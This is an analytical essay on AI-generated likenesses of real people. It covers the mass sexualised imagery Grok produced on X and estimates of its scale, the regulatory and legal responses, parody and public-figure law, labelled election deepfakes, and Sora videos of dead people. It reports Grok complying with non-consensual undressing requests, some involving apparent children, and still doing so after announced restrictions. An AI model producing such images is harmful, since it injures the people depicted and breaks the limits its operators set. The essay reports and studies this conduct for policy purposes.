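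Conger and colleagues concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women, and called this a conservative figure. To make the estimate, they ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find pictures containing women and the other to judge whether a picture was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand.

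The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, analysed a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images that probably showed children, which implies about 23,000 in total, or one every 41 seconds by the calculation in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Because the estimate of 23,000 is based on only 101 images, chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

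The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. CCDH included men and children, covered two more days and counted any image of someone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, which would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini. CCDH also did not assess whether the people shown had consented (Particle.news, *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*), so its total is not a count of sexualised deepfakes. For similar reasons, the 23,000 images of children may not all meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, although *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes them that way.

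These doubts don't change the scale of the problem much. Even if three-quarters of the 1.8 million images in the lower estimate showed invented women or women who had agreed, 450,000 would remain. That is more than ten times the 43,000 sexual deepfake videos on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, at its peak in 2023.

### What xAI restricted and what it left open

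On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it announced that nobody could use the account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also said it would stop Grok from undressing real people where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Musk posted the same day that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow upper-body nudity only for imaginary adults.

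Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. A reporter for The Verge later uploaded photographs of himself and asked Grok, which could not verify his consent, to remove his clothes. Grok did so for free in the app, on the website and through the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

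Fontana and colleagues measured what Grok's public account did after the restrictions. From 19 February to 27 March 2026 they collected about 2 million public conversations, including 50,041 in which Grok had made an image that they could still examine. They used an AI model to search for conversations in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. The model flagged 2,643, and one researcher checked them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person shown, and excluding these lowers the rate to 2.94%.

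Comparing this 3% with CCDH's 65% does not show how much abuse the restrictions stopped, because CCDH counted every sexualised image, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok had carried out. Fontana and colleagues also have no figures from before the restrictions. Their results do show that the restrictions often failed, since confirmed cases appeared throughout the five weeks and exceeded 6% of the conversations with images on one day.

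About 81% of the people depicted appeared to be women. In 86% of the conversations, users targeted only one person. The researchers' model classified nearly a quarter of the people depicted as private individuals, but it classified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time, so that share is very rough. Musk was among the public figures users targeted most often.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of them. Banning those nine would have helped, but 669 users appeared only once in the sample. Even if X had banned every user immediately after their first confirmed case, 55% of the cases would still have happened. A ban can't protect the first person a user targets, so the generator itself has to refuse.

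A rule for those refusals is hard to write. Three-quarters of the conversations combined several kinds of change, many of which would be harmless in another picture. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend checks that consider the original photograph, the conversation and the result together, before anything is published. Three of them independently judged the same 200 conversations and agreed on most. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether a picture showed a real person, or whether an edit had made it more intimate.

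Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

In June 2026, WIRED found that Grok's platform still hosted highly sexualised AI pictures of prominent women, made without their consent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the links that WIRED found. Old pictures can stay online after a company fixes its generator, so this finding alone doesn't show that Grok was still making them.

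### Investigations and lawsuits

Governments reacted within days. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists the UK, France, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Japan and the Philippines among the countries that opened investigations, demanded removals or temporarily blocked Grok. The table shows the main proceedings in Europe and the two newest American lawsuits. Its sources are Privacy International, Vergnolle, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) and Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026).

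| Who is acting | What they are examining or alleging | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Whether X met its legal duties to assess risks and protect users from illegal content | Open since 12 January 2026; deciding whether X broke the law |
| European Commission | Whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok under the EU's Digital Services Act | Undecided on 3 December |
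| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Whether X used people's personal data lawfully and built in safeguards | Under investigation in May |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Whether Grok's use of personal data was lawful, fair and transparent | Under investigation in May |
| Virginia | That the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards | Sued on 23 November; unresolved |
| Oregon | The same, and that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful | Sued on 23 November; unresolved |

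In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content and the way X handles complaints. It had found that some users could see pornography without verifying their age, and X had since changed its systems to block this. If Ofcom thinks X broke the law on illegal content, it must first publish a provisional decision and let the company respond. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom has limited powers over standalone chatbots. This matters because the Grok app remained open after X restricted Grok's public account.

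The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok as a possible risk in any of its three annual risk reports. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so the reports should have covered it. The Commission has not yet decided the matter. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.

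Virginia and Oregon used consumer protection laws to sue SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X, and several of its companies. Both attorneys general argue that Musk's businesses harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, also says the companies knowingly left out necessary safeguards and saw their absence as "a feature, not a bug" (Oregon Department of Justice, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026).

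On the day of the lawsuits, X's safety team replied that both services ban sexual images of children and non-consensual explicit pictures of real people. It said users had deliberately got around the safeguards and that the company had since strengthened them. Virginia alleges that people could still make abusive images after X restricted some features to paying users. The courts will have to compare what the companies promised with how Grok behaved at the time.

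Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000. Oregon wants the court to count every misleading statement or omission separately. Both states also want court orders, which could matter more than the fines if the orders force the companies to change how Grok handles photographs.

Other lawsuits make more serious allegations, including that xAI trained a model on child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If the report is right, the team's small size would help explain the failures, but it wouldn't show that anyone intended them.

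### When everyone can see that a picture is fake

Anyone who saw one of these pictures in its original thread could usually see the request and that Grok had carried it out, and often the original photograph too. Few platform labels give viewers that much information. The pictures still caused trouble, which suggests that knowing a picture is artificial is not enough to make it acceptable.

The edited pictures plainly caused trouble. On 5 January one woman demanded the immediate deletion of a sexualised picture of herself, writing "I didn't give you my permission". She objected to the lack of consent and didn't say that anyone might think the picture was real. One post can't show how everyone depicted felt, but hers is consistent with the accounts of the Australian victims whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed.

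The legal cases don't seem to depend on viewers being fooled either. Virginia and Oregon allege deception about the safeguards the companies promised, not about whether the pictures were real. European data protection authorities argue that turning an ordinary photograph of an identifiable person into a sexual image may be an unlawful use of that person's data. A label would not resolve that objection, because it doesn't give the company permission to use the photograph.

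Some people may still have believed the pictures, since copies can circulate without the request that explained them. Nobody appears to have studied what viewers thought, so we can't tell how much of the harm would have remained if every viewer had known they were fake. The case is good evidence that openness about AI didn't make sexualised deepfakes acceptable. It tells us little about the labelled picture of a politician's arrest, because the outcry was about sexual images and much of it concerned children.

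### When making a picture also publishes it

Fontana and colleagues describe four steps once needed to make and spread a sexualised deepfake: finding a suitable tool, obtaining a photograph of the person, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, one public reply could do all of this. The photograph was often already there, and Grok's account published the result.

The company's account posted the edited pictures publicly, so users could not look at a finished picture before deciding whether to share it. This also made the account the publisher, which makes it harder to treat the company as a toolmaker whose customers misbehaved later. A rule could have required a label on every picture, but the person shown would still have found the picture in public, perhaps under their own post.

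Once an image was published, the people in it could only ask for its removal. In a 2024 audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported images to X as non-consensual nudity. X removed none of them within three weeks, but it quickly removed images that the researchers reported for breach of copyright. X may have improved since, but a company that publishes images as soon as it makes them has to stop the harmful ones before publication, either before generating them or immediately afterwards.

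Public posting at least let outsiders see what Grok was doing. After X refused their request for research data, Fontana and colleagues counted its images using ten accounts of their own, probably in breach of X's rules. Private generation in the app gives users a chance to think before they publish, but it hides the pictures from researchers and from the people shown in them. Some of the abuse may have moved to the app since January, and outsiders have no comparable way to measure it.

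## Should public figures and satire be treated differently?

Musk was among the public figures Grok's users targeted most often. Few people would want a rule that let him forbid every joke about himself, and the picture of a politician in handcuffs could be a similar joke. The argument for giving public figures less control over depictions of themselves is much older than AI, and US courts have spent decades working out its limits.

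The US definition of a public figure comes from libel law. In Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), the Supreme Court recognised some people as public figures on every issue because they are so famous or powerful, and others on a single issue because they pushed themselves into a controversy to influence it. Public officials already faced a similarly high bar to winning a libel case. The Court gave public figures less protection than private citizens because public figures can usually get the media to carry their reply, and most of them chose public life.

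A stronger reason to treat public figures differently is that many of them have power over other people. Under a consent rule, a senator could let the campaign generate a heroic portrait and stop critics from generating unflattering ones. Pictures also reach people whom written criticism doesn't. The cartoonist Thomas Nast attacked the corrupt New York politician William Tweed in the 1870s, and according to legend, Tweed complained that his voters couldn't read but could understand pictures.

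This argument is about ordinary people mocking the powerful. It gives much less support to a government or national party that makes fakes of its critics, as the White House did when it posted the altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

### The parody that nobody believed

In 1983 the pornographic magazine Hustler parodied an advertising campaign in which celebrities described their "first time" drinking Campari. In the fake interview, Jerry Falwell, a Baptist minister and leader of the conservative group Moral Majority, recalled drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. Hustler included a disclaimer in small print at the bottom that the parody was not to be taken seriously. Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would think the parody described real events, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

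The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award in Hustler Magazine v. Falwell (1988). It held that public figures cannot win damages for the distress a publication causes unless it contains a false statement of fact, and the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Falwell could not meet this test because the jury had found no factual claim in the parody. The justices thought "outrageousness" was too subjective a test, because jurors could use it to punish opinions they disliked, and noted that political cartoonists often intend to hurt their subjects.

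The decision therefore protects ridicule only if people can tell it is invented, but many deepfakes look real. Hustler's readers could tell from the story itself that it was invented, and the small print only confirmed this. If the magazine had instead published a realistic video of Falwell drinking from a bottle before a sermon, some viewers would have believed it, and only the small print could have corrected them.

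### What realism changes

A cartoon of a politician in handcuffs expresses the opinion that the politician belongs in jail, but a photorealistic version also looks like evidence of an arrest. The politician can deny the arrest, but a denial may not undo the damage. Fact-checks repaired much of the harm from the fake scandals in Dan's experiment but not from the fake speeches in Hameleers's. The Court's confidence in public figures' ability to reply may therefore be justified for only some deepfakes.

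Sexual depictions need separate treatment. People used Grok to make pictures undressing actresses and musicians as well as private women. Such a picture contains no criticism of how a woman acts or sings, or of how a minister runs her department. Being famous doesn't mean a woman has consented, and it means more people will see the picture. If women expect to be depicted this way when they stand for office, some will decide not to stand.

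Falwell's case shows why a test of believability isn't enough to screen out sexualised deepfakes. If someone turned the outhouse story into a realistic video, hardly anyone would believe it, so it would pass the test. It would still be a sexualised deepfake of Falwell and his mother, who was not a public figure. A system that allows more ridicule of public figures can still refuse to show them in sexual scenes.

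### A parody advertisement in two courts

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a fake campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. An AI imitation of her voice described her as "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented Kohls.

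One of the laws, AB 2839, let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue over it. The law applied to content that would look authentic to a reasonable person and was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances, among other things. Satire was exempt from the ban only if it carried a notice, in lettering of a set size, that it had been manipulated for satire or parody.

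Kohls and two other plaintiffs won in August 2025, when Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California granted them summary judgment (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But the law penalised only fakes that hurt a candidate, not those that helped one, and California had not shown that less restrictive measures would fail. Mendez suggested that a narrower law could cover false statements about when, where or how to vote, or allow only harmed candidates to sue.

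California argued that the law did not apply to parody, because parody doesn't claim to be an authentic record. Mendez disagreed, since ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. The state had said earlier in the case that a voter could have believed the Harris video, and at the final hearing its lawyer would not say whether the law covered it. Satirists would therefore feel forced to add the disclaimer, which would fill the whole screen in many videos. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke". The rule would have failed even without the size requirement, because it would still have singled out satire for labelling.

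The First Amendment restricts governments, so this ruling does not stop a company from labelling the pictures its own system makes. Mendez's point about comedy still applies to companies, but how much it applies depends on the label. Kohls labelled his video a parody, apparently without spoiling it for the many viewers who enjoyed it, but Musk shared it on X without that label. A notice across the whole screen would have been much harder to separate from the video, but it would have spoiled most of the comedy.

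Mendez may have expected too much of the alternatives. He cited evidence from the plaintiffs' expert that Community Notes (corrections that X's users write) and Grok were already working on a large scale. About four months later, Grok misidentified the fake picture of Maduro as genuine in replies to some users.

The ruling bars California from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs, but not against others. The state has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the briefs concern the other law, AB 2655. That law would have required large platforms to block deceptive election content, but Mendez found that a federal statute on platforms' liability overrode it, as MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports. When Mendez first blocked AB 2839, he left in force a separate California rule requiring candidates and political committees to disclose AI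 in their advertisements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

Kohls also challenged a Minnesota law that makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without their consent shortly before an election, if the aim is to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law covers only deepfakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit ruled that Kohls could not challenge the law because the law did not cover the labelled video. A viewer who knew the video was a parody could not reasonably interpret it as "stating actual facts", a phrase that goes back to the Falwell case.

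The court found that the law arguably did apply to Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator, because she had reshared Musk's post, which had no label. It still refused to suspend the law because she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for herself. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, quotes the decision at length in *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

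In a request for a rehearing, which the court refused, Kohls's lawyers objected that the word "parody" was in the video's title and not in the video, while Minnesota's definition depends on how realistic the video is (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2026). The objection matters to anyone who runs a generator because the person who posts the video writes its title, and under the Eighth Circuit's reasoning the title can determine whether the post is legal.

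No court has yet ruled on whether Minnesota's law violates the First Amendment. X Corp. has brought its own challenge, and MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that a judge rejected its argument about platform liability without deciding the free-speech claim. The state has since asked the court to dismiss X's amended case, arguing that the company faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

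Other states have lost similar cases. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026 because it restricted political speech based on its content and speaker. The Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) exempts satire and parody, but people still disagreed about what counted. A political committee drew three complaints after sending voters AI images of three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). The day before a court hearing, the state's election regulator concluded that the mailings were satire, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), an announcement by the committee's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Hansen's *Federal judge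 says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reported that the judge later ruled for the committee. Still, a voter could easily have missed the satire, because politicians do hold pride flags.

### James Talarico's own words

In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm, released an AI-generated video of James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. The fake Talarico stands smiling in front of a Texas flag and reads out social media posts that the real Talarico wrote years earlier. In one he calls "radicalized white men" the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. A voice whispers "white men", and the fake Talarico adds, "So true. So true." The words "AI-generated" appear in small type in the lower right corner, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

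A viewer who notices the label learns that no camera recorded Talarico saying this, but not which words are his. The viewer also doesn't learn that Talarico wrote the post about terrorism in 2021 while discussing recent mass shootings, as The Texas Tribune reported. The label could even lead viewers to conclude wrongly that Talarico never wrote the posts. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels on AI images made people less willing to believe true claims. A notice that Talarico wrote the posts years ago and that the committee invented the comments would have been more useful.

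The NRSC defended the video as accurate and said it had used AI to "visualize Talarico reading his own words" and had included a disclaimer. But The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops* describes how the video also displayed the posts on screen. Voters could have read them there without the deepfake, or a narrator could have read them aloud. The deepfake added a fabricated performance in which Talarico appeared to enjoy the words.

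It is unknown whether viewers noticed the label, and no published study appears to have measured their reactions to the video. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the label "all but invisible" in its statement *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*. Political strategists and experts told Reuters that such advertisements seem to work, and Daniel Schiff of Purdue University said research suggests that disclaimers don't stop false advertisements from persuading voters. An experiment could show some people screenshots of the posts, others a narrator reading them, and others the deepfake with or without its label. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the fake performance from the effect of what Talarico wrote.

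Talarico could at least answer the attacks with an advertisement of his own, in which he walks past television sets showing them and says he doesn't need AI to criticise his opponent (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical*). Shuham also cites an estimate by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, that campaigns spent over $137 million on advertisements made or enhanced with AI in this election cycle, up from $50,000 in 2024. The project found more than 220 advertisements with AI-generated material, most of which did not disclose it, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026).

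### Recognising a joke before anyone posts it

A generator cannot verify where its output will go, and people planning to deceive can claim that they want satire. It can, however, examine the picture or video itself. It could assess whether people would still recognise the joke if someone cropped off the label and posted the result without a caption.

The table applies this test to the Talarico video and three other advertisements that Reuters describes. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has tested these videos on viewers.

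| Advertisement | What the makers invented | Would the joke survive without a label? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| James Talarico reads out his old posts | The performance and the added comments | No. Most of the words are real and the setting is ordinary |
| Senator Jon Ossoff says he has only seen a farm on Instagram | The performance and the words | Probably not. It sounds like an embarrassing slip |
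| Governor Abigail Spanberger promises "commie socialist Marxism" | Some of the footage and words, mixed with a real speech | For many viewers, but the real footage makes the rest more believable |
| Senator John Cornyn dances with a Democratic congresswoman | The dance | Probably. The narrator says they are "perfectly in step" in private |

The test catches the Talarico video even though its makers labelled it and used mostly real quotations. It doesn't require the system to judge whether a joke is funny or fair, and it applies equally to both parties' jokes.

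It has several weaknesses. An absurd detail may not discredit the rest of a picture. Gemini, for example, dismissed only the McDonald's character in Novak's fake picture of Trump and Paxton. What counts as absurd can also change overnight. Most people would have taken a picture of American soldiers holding Maduro for fiction on 2 January 2026 and for news a day later. A system whose knowledge is out of date could allow such a picture as obvious fantasy.

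The wording of a request sometimes suggests an intent to deceive. Weber asked for a "granular photo" of Maduro, and a joke rarely needs to look like a news photograph. Requests for security-camera footage or a police mugshot should raise the same suspicion, though a film-maker or a teacher might have a good reason to ask. Some fakes are dangerous enough to refuse whatever their purpose. A realistic video of an election official announcing the wrong polling day could cause people to miss the vote, and Mendez thought that even a law might be able to forbid false statements of that kind.

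Deadpan satire would lose the most, because it works by making the audience take it seriously for a moment. Kohls's Harris video might fail the test, since some people believed it. A company that refused to make it would be limiting political humour because of the least attentive viewers, but one that allowed it would be relying on everyone who shared the video to keep the label, and Musk shared it without the label.

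### Offering a cartoon instead

A system could avoid part of this dilemma by offering a cartoon whenever someone asks for a realistic picture of a politician in an invented scene. A user who asked for the politician in handcuffs would get a recognizable drawing that made the same accusation. Even without a label, anyone who saw it would know it was not a photograph of a real arrest.

Many political jokes would lose little as cartoons. Cornyn could dance with his opponent in a cartoon, and voters would understand the accusation just as well. A cartoon Talarico could read the same posts, and the committee would lose only the impression that he had performed them on camera. Dan's comparison of video with text suggests that using a cartoon could also reduce the damage to a politician's reputation. But no known experiment has compared a cartoon with a photorealistic picture of the same scene,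 and a cartoon makes a stronger impression than a paragraph.

Refusing to make realistic depictions would hurt parody more than other kinds of satire, because parody works by imitation. A fake campaign advertisement is funny partly because it looks and sounds like a real one. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California noted in Kohls's case that parody by definition copies the style of its target. Voices also have no obvious equivalent of a cartoon. The nearest is an exaggerated impression that nobody could confuse with the real speaker. Human comedians can do this, but a voice generator might have to distort the voice. A cartoon would also be useless to teachers who want to show a class how convincing fakes can be.

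Drawings can cause problems even if they deceive nobody. A sexual cartoon of a woman in politics can still humiliate her, so the rule against sexual depictions has to cover drawings too. A user could also take a cartoon to another company's tool and ask for a photorealistic version. Because this requires an extra step and a less careful company, the compromise would stop impulsive users more often than determined ones.

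Cartoons are a good default for invented scenes that could be mistaken for news, such as arrests, collapses and confessions. They are a poor substitute for realistic images when the scene is plainly impossible. No reasonable viewer would believe a photorealistic image of a prime minister riding a giant snail through parliament, so drawing it as a cartoon would lose some of the comedy without preventing any false beliefs.

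### People who went viral

Suppose a passenger films a bus driver losing her temper, and 20 million people watch the clip. Users then ask an image generator for pictures of her. She is famous for now, but she has no power over the people mocking her and no press office to answer them.

Publicity alone doesn't make someone a public figure in US libel law. In Wolston v. Reader's Digest (1979), the Supreme Court held that a man had not become one when newspapers covered his failure to appear before a grand jury investigating Soviet spies. He had not tried to influence any public debate. The bus driver has an even stronger claim to remain private, since she attracted attention only by having a bad day at work.

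The idea that someone can be a public figure on only one issue is more useful here than a list of famous names. If the driver starts a campaign about violence against transport workers, people may reasonably caricature her as a campaigner, but that doesn't justify depicting her children, health or love life. Until she starts campaigning, a generator should treat her like any other private person, even if millions of people know her face.

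Legal status can also be a poor guide to how much harm a fake will do. A town council candidate is legally a public figure, but most voters know as little about the candidate as Clark and Lewandowsky's participants knew about the invented official John Carter. A film star has millions of admirers who might doubt a damaging video, but usually holds no office, so ridiculing the star does not serve as a check on power.

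The model that Fontana and colleagues used misjudged who was public, and other systems will often do the same. A system that receives an uploaded photograph may also be unable to identify the person in it. Treating a private person as a celebrity exposes someone who can't easily respond, while the opposite mistake denies a user one picture of someone whom other people can still draw or write about. In doubtful cases, it is safer to assume that the person is private.

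Levy Armstrong is a borderline case too. She is a civil rights attorney, and two government accounts had publicised her arrest, so a cartoonist could fairly have drawn her at the protest or in handcuffs. The White House's picture would not qualify for an exception even if she were as famous as the president, because it altered a real photograph to falsely show her crying, and nothing in it looked like a joke.

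## Who may decide how the dead are depicted?

The US Supreme Court gave public figures less protection in libel cases partly because they can respond publicly. Dead public figures can't, and their families generally can't sue for libel on their behalf in the US. The dead also had less protection than the living when OpenAI launched its Sora app on 30 September 2025. OpenAI tried to block videos of living public figures who had not registered their own likeness, but users could make fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025).

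### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

Some of the most widely shared Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. showed him stealing from a grocery store or speeding away from the police. In another, he made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. These videos had labels, at least at first. OpenAI promised in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that every video would have a visible watermark at launch.

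Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father and added that "it's NOT what he'd want". The comedian George Carlin's daughter was getting emails about such videos every day, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). The families who complained were not worried mainly about deception. OpenAI told Axios there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. It said representatives of the "recently deceased" could ask it to stop, but did not explain what "recently" meant.

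About a week later, OpenAI paused all depictions of King at his estate's request. Their joint statement, quoted in *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* (Graves, 2025), offered estates an opt-out without limiting it to the "recently" deceased. King had been dead for 57 years, so the old limit would have been hard to defend. Graves sympathised with the family but feared a precedent that powerful living people could use to press AI companies for the same favour.

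An opt-out also leaves it to relatives to object. Malcolm X's daughter had objected too, but *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* notes that other famous historical figures remained available after the pause on depictions of King.

The arrangement did not last long. In *Creating with Sora safely* (March 2026), OpenAI promised visible watermarks on "many" videos instead of all, and did not mention the dead. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the version that developers could build into their own products. OpenAI's offer to let estates opt out of "Sora cameos" therefore no longer applies to anything.

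### Can anyone wrong a dead person?

Zelda Williams complained that the videos hurt her and that her father would not have wanted them. Her father's wishes are a separate reason to object only if people can wrong someone who no longer exists. Heathwood's impression, in *Posthumous Harm* (2026), is that most people think events after your death can't harm you.

Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that the dead have no interests and the living owe them nothing, because an interest has to belong to somebody and after death there is nobody for it to belong to. *The interests of the dead* contrasts this with the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that some of a person's interests survive death, much as the debts and claims of an estate do.

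According to Hauskeller (2017), George Pitcher held that if you break a promise to someone who has died, or falsely accuse them of a crime, you wrong the person who was once alive. On Pitcher's view, the King videos could have harmed the living King even though they appeared decades after his murder, because a later event can make something true of an earlier time without causing anything to happen then. If the world blew up during the next presidency, it would be true today that the current president is the second-to-last. Similarly, a betrayal after your death can make it true that you trusted the wrong person.

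Critics answer that the betrayal still made no difference to how your life went. Feinberg thought the same could be said of some harms to the living. If people in a distant town come to despise you because of a lie and you never find out, you have still lost something you cared about. Someone who thinks a harm must be felt will reject both examples, and the argument then reaches roughly the same impasse as Kirkpatrick's discussion of private deepfakes.

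On Pitcher and Feinberg's view, the value of a label depends on what the dead person cared about. If King cared about what people believed he had done, a label on the grocery store video protects him fairly well. It protects him less well from ridicule, since a viewer may remember the monkey noises the next time they hear the speech. If Robin Williams wanted nobody else to perform as him, a label doesn't help him.

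If only survivors can be harmed, a label helps little when they already know the depiction is fake. Zelda Williams knew the videos were fake, and it would have helped her more if people had stopped sending them to her. This view also has awkward results, since it doesn't protect someone who dies without close family or friends. And if a man refuses to let anyone recreate him, but his children want a recreation and enjoy it, then on this view nobody seems to have grounds for complaint.

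People who hold this view can reply that the living benefit from a custom of respecting last wishes, because everybody will one day depend on it. That is a good reason to follow wishes people have stated, but it doesn't help with the many people who never stated any.

The public seems to care a great deal about the stated wishes of the dead. In *Digital Cloning of the Dead* (2024), Masaki Iwasaki asked 222 American adults about making a digital version of a fictional dead woman. 58% found it acceptable if she had agreed in advance, compared with 3% if she had refused. The survey was small and the case hypothetical, but a gap of 55 percentage points is too large to be explained by sampling error. The result is hard to reconcile with Heathwood's impression, unless people think that ignoring a refusal can be wrong without harming anyone.

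### A courtroom, an interview and a private chat

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, an army veteran, in a road-rage incident in Arizona. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI version of him forgave Horcasitas. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script. The AI version explained what it was at the start, so nobody in the courtroom had reason to mistake the video for a recording of Pelkey. The judge, Todd Lang, said he loved it and that the forgiveness felt genuine. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than prosecutors had requested.

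The disclaimer made clear that Pelkey had not recorded the message, but it was not evidence that he would have forgiven his killer, as the judge seemed to conclude. Wales had some claim to know whether he would have. She was not ready to forgive Horcasitas herself and wanted the maximum sentence, so she was evidently not just giving her own opinion in her brother's voice. But she could have stood up and said, "I think Chris would have forgiven you," which would have made it obvious to the judge that this was a guess.

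In court, a persuasive depiction of a dead person can also seriously harm the defendant. Horcasitas's lawyer said an appeals court would probably consider whether the judge had relied on the video improperly. The sentence gives little sign that the video's message of forgiveness made the judge more lenient.

Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him and 16 other people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. On what would have been his 25th birthday, in August 2025, the journalist Jim Acosta published an interview with an AI version of him that his parents had created. The AI version called for stronger gun laws. Nobody hid how it was made, but many viewers were appalled, and some asked why Acosta hadn't interviewed one of the students who survived. Oliver's father replied that the real problem was that someone had shot his son, not the AI.

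If only survivors count, it is hard to object to the interview, since Oliver's parents were the people closest to him and wanted it. On Pitcher's view, the interview is more troubling than the Pelkey video. Wales chose every sentence her brother's likeness spoke, whereas Oliver's likeness answered an interviewer's questions, apparently with words a system had composed. The answers were also guesses about what a boy who died at 17 would think seven years later. A reading of things he had written would have been much less likely to give him opinions he never held.

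Chatbots and avatars for mourners, sometimes called griefbots, usually have only one user. The mourner often supplies the dead person's messages or recordings, and so already knows without a notice that the result is artificial. For *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who were using chatbots. Some chatbots simulated the dead person, while others acted as a listener, a friend or an emotion coach.

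The interviews show that some people find griefbots useful for more than pretending that the dead person is back. They can't show whether griefbots help mourners in general, because they covered only active users, and people who found a griefbot upsetting would probably have stopped using it. There was also no comparison group of mourners who didn't use a chatbot. A proper trial would need to follow mourners with and without griefbots for months, because a griefbot that comforts a widow in the first week might later make it harder for her to accept the death.

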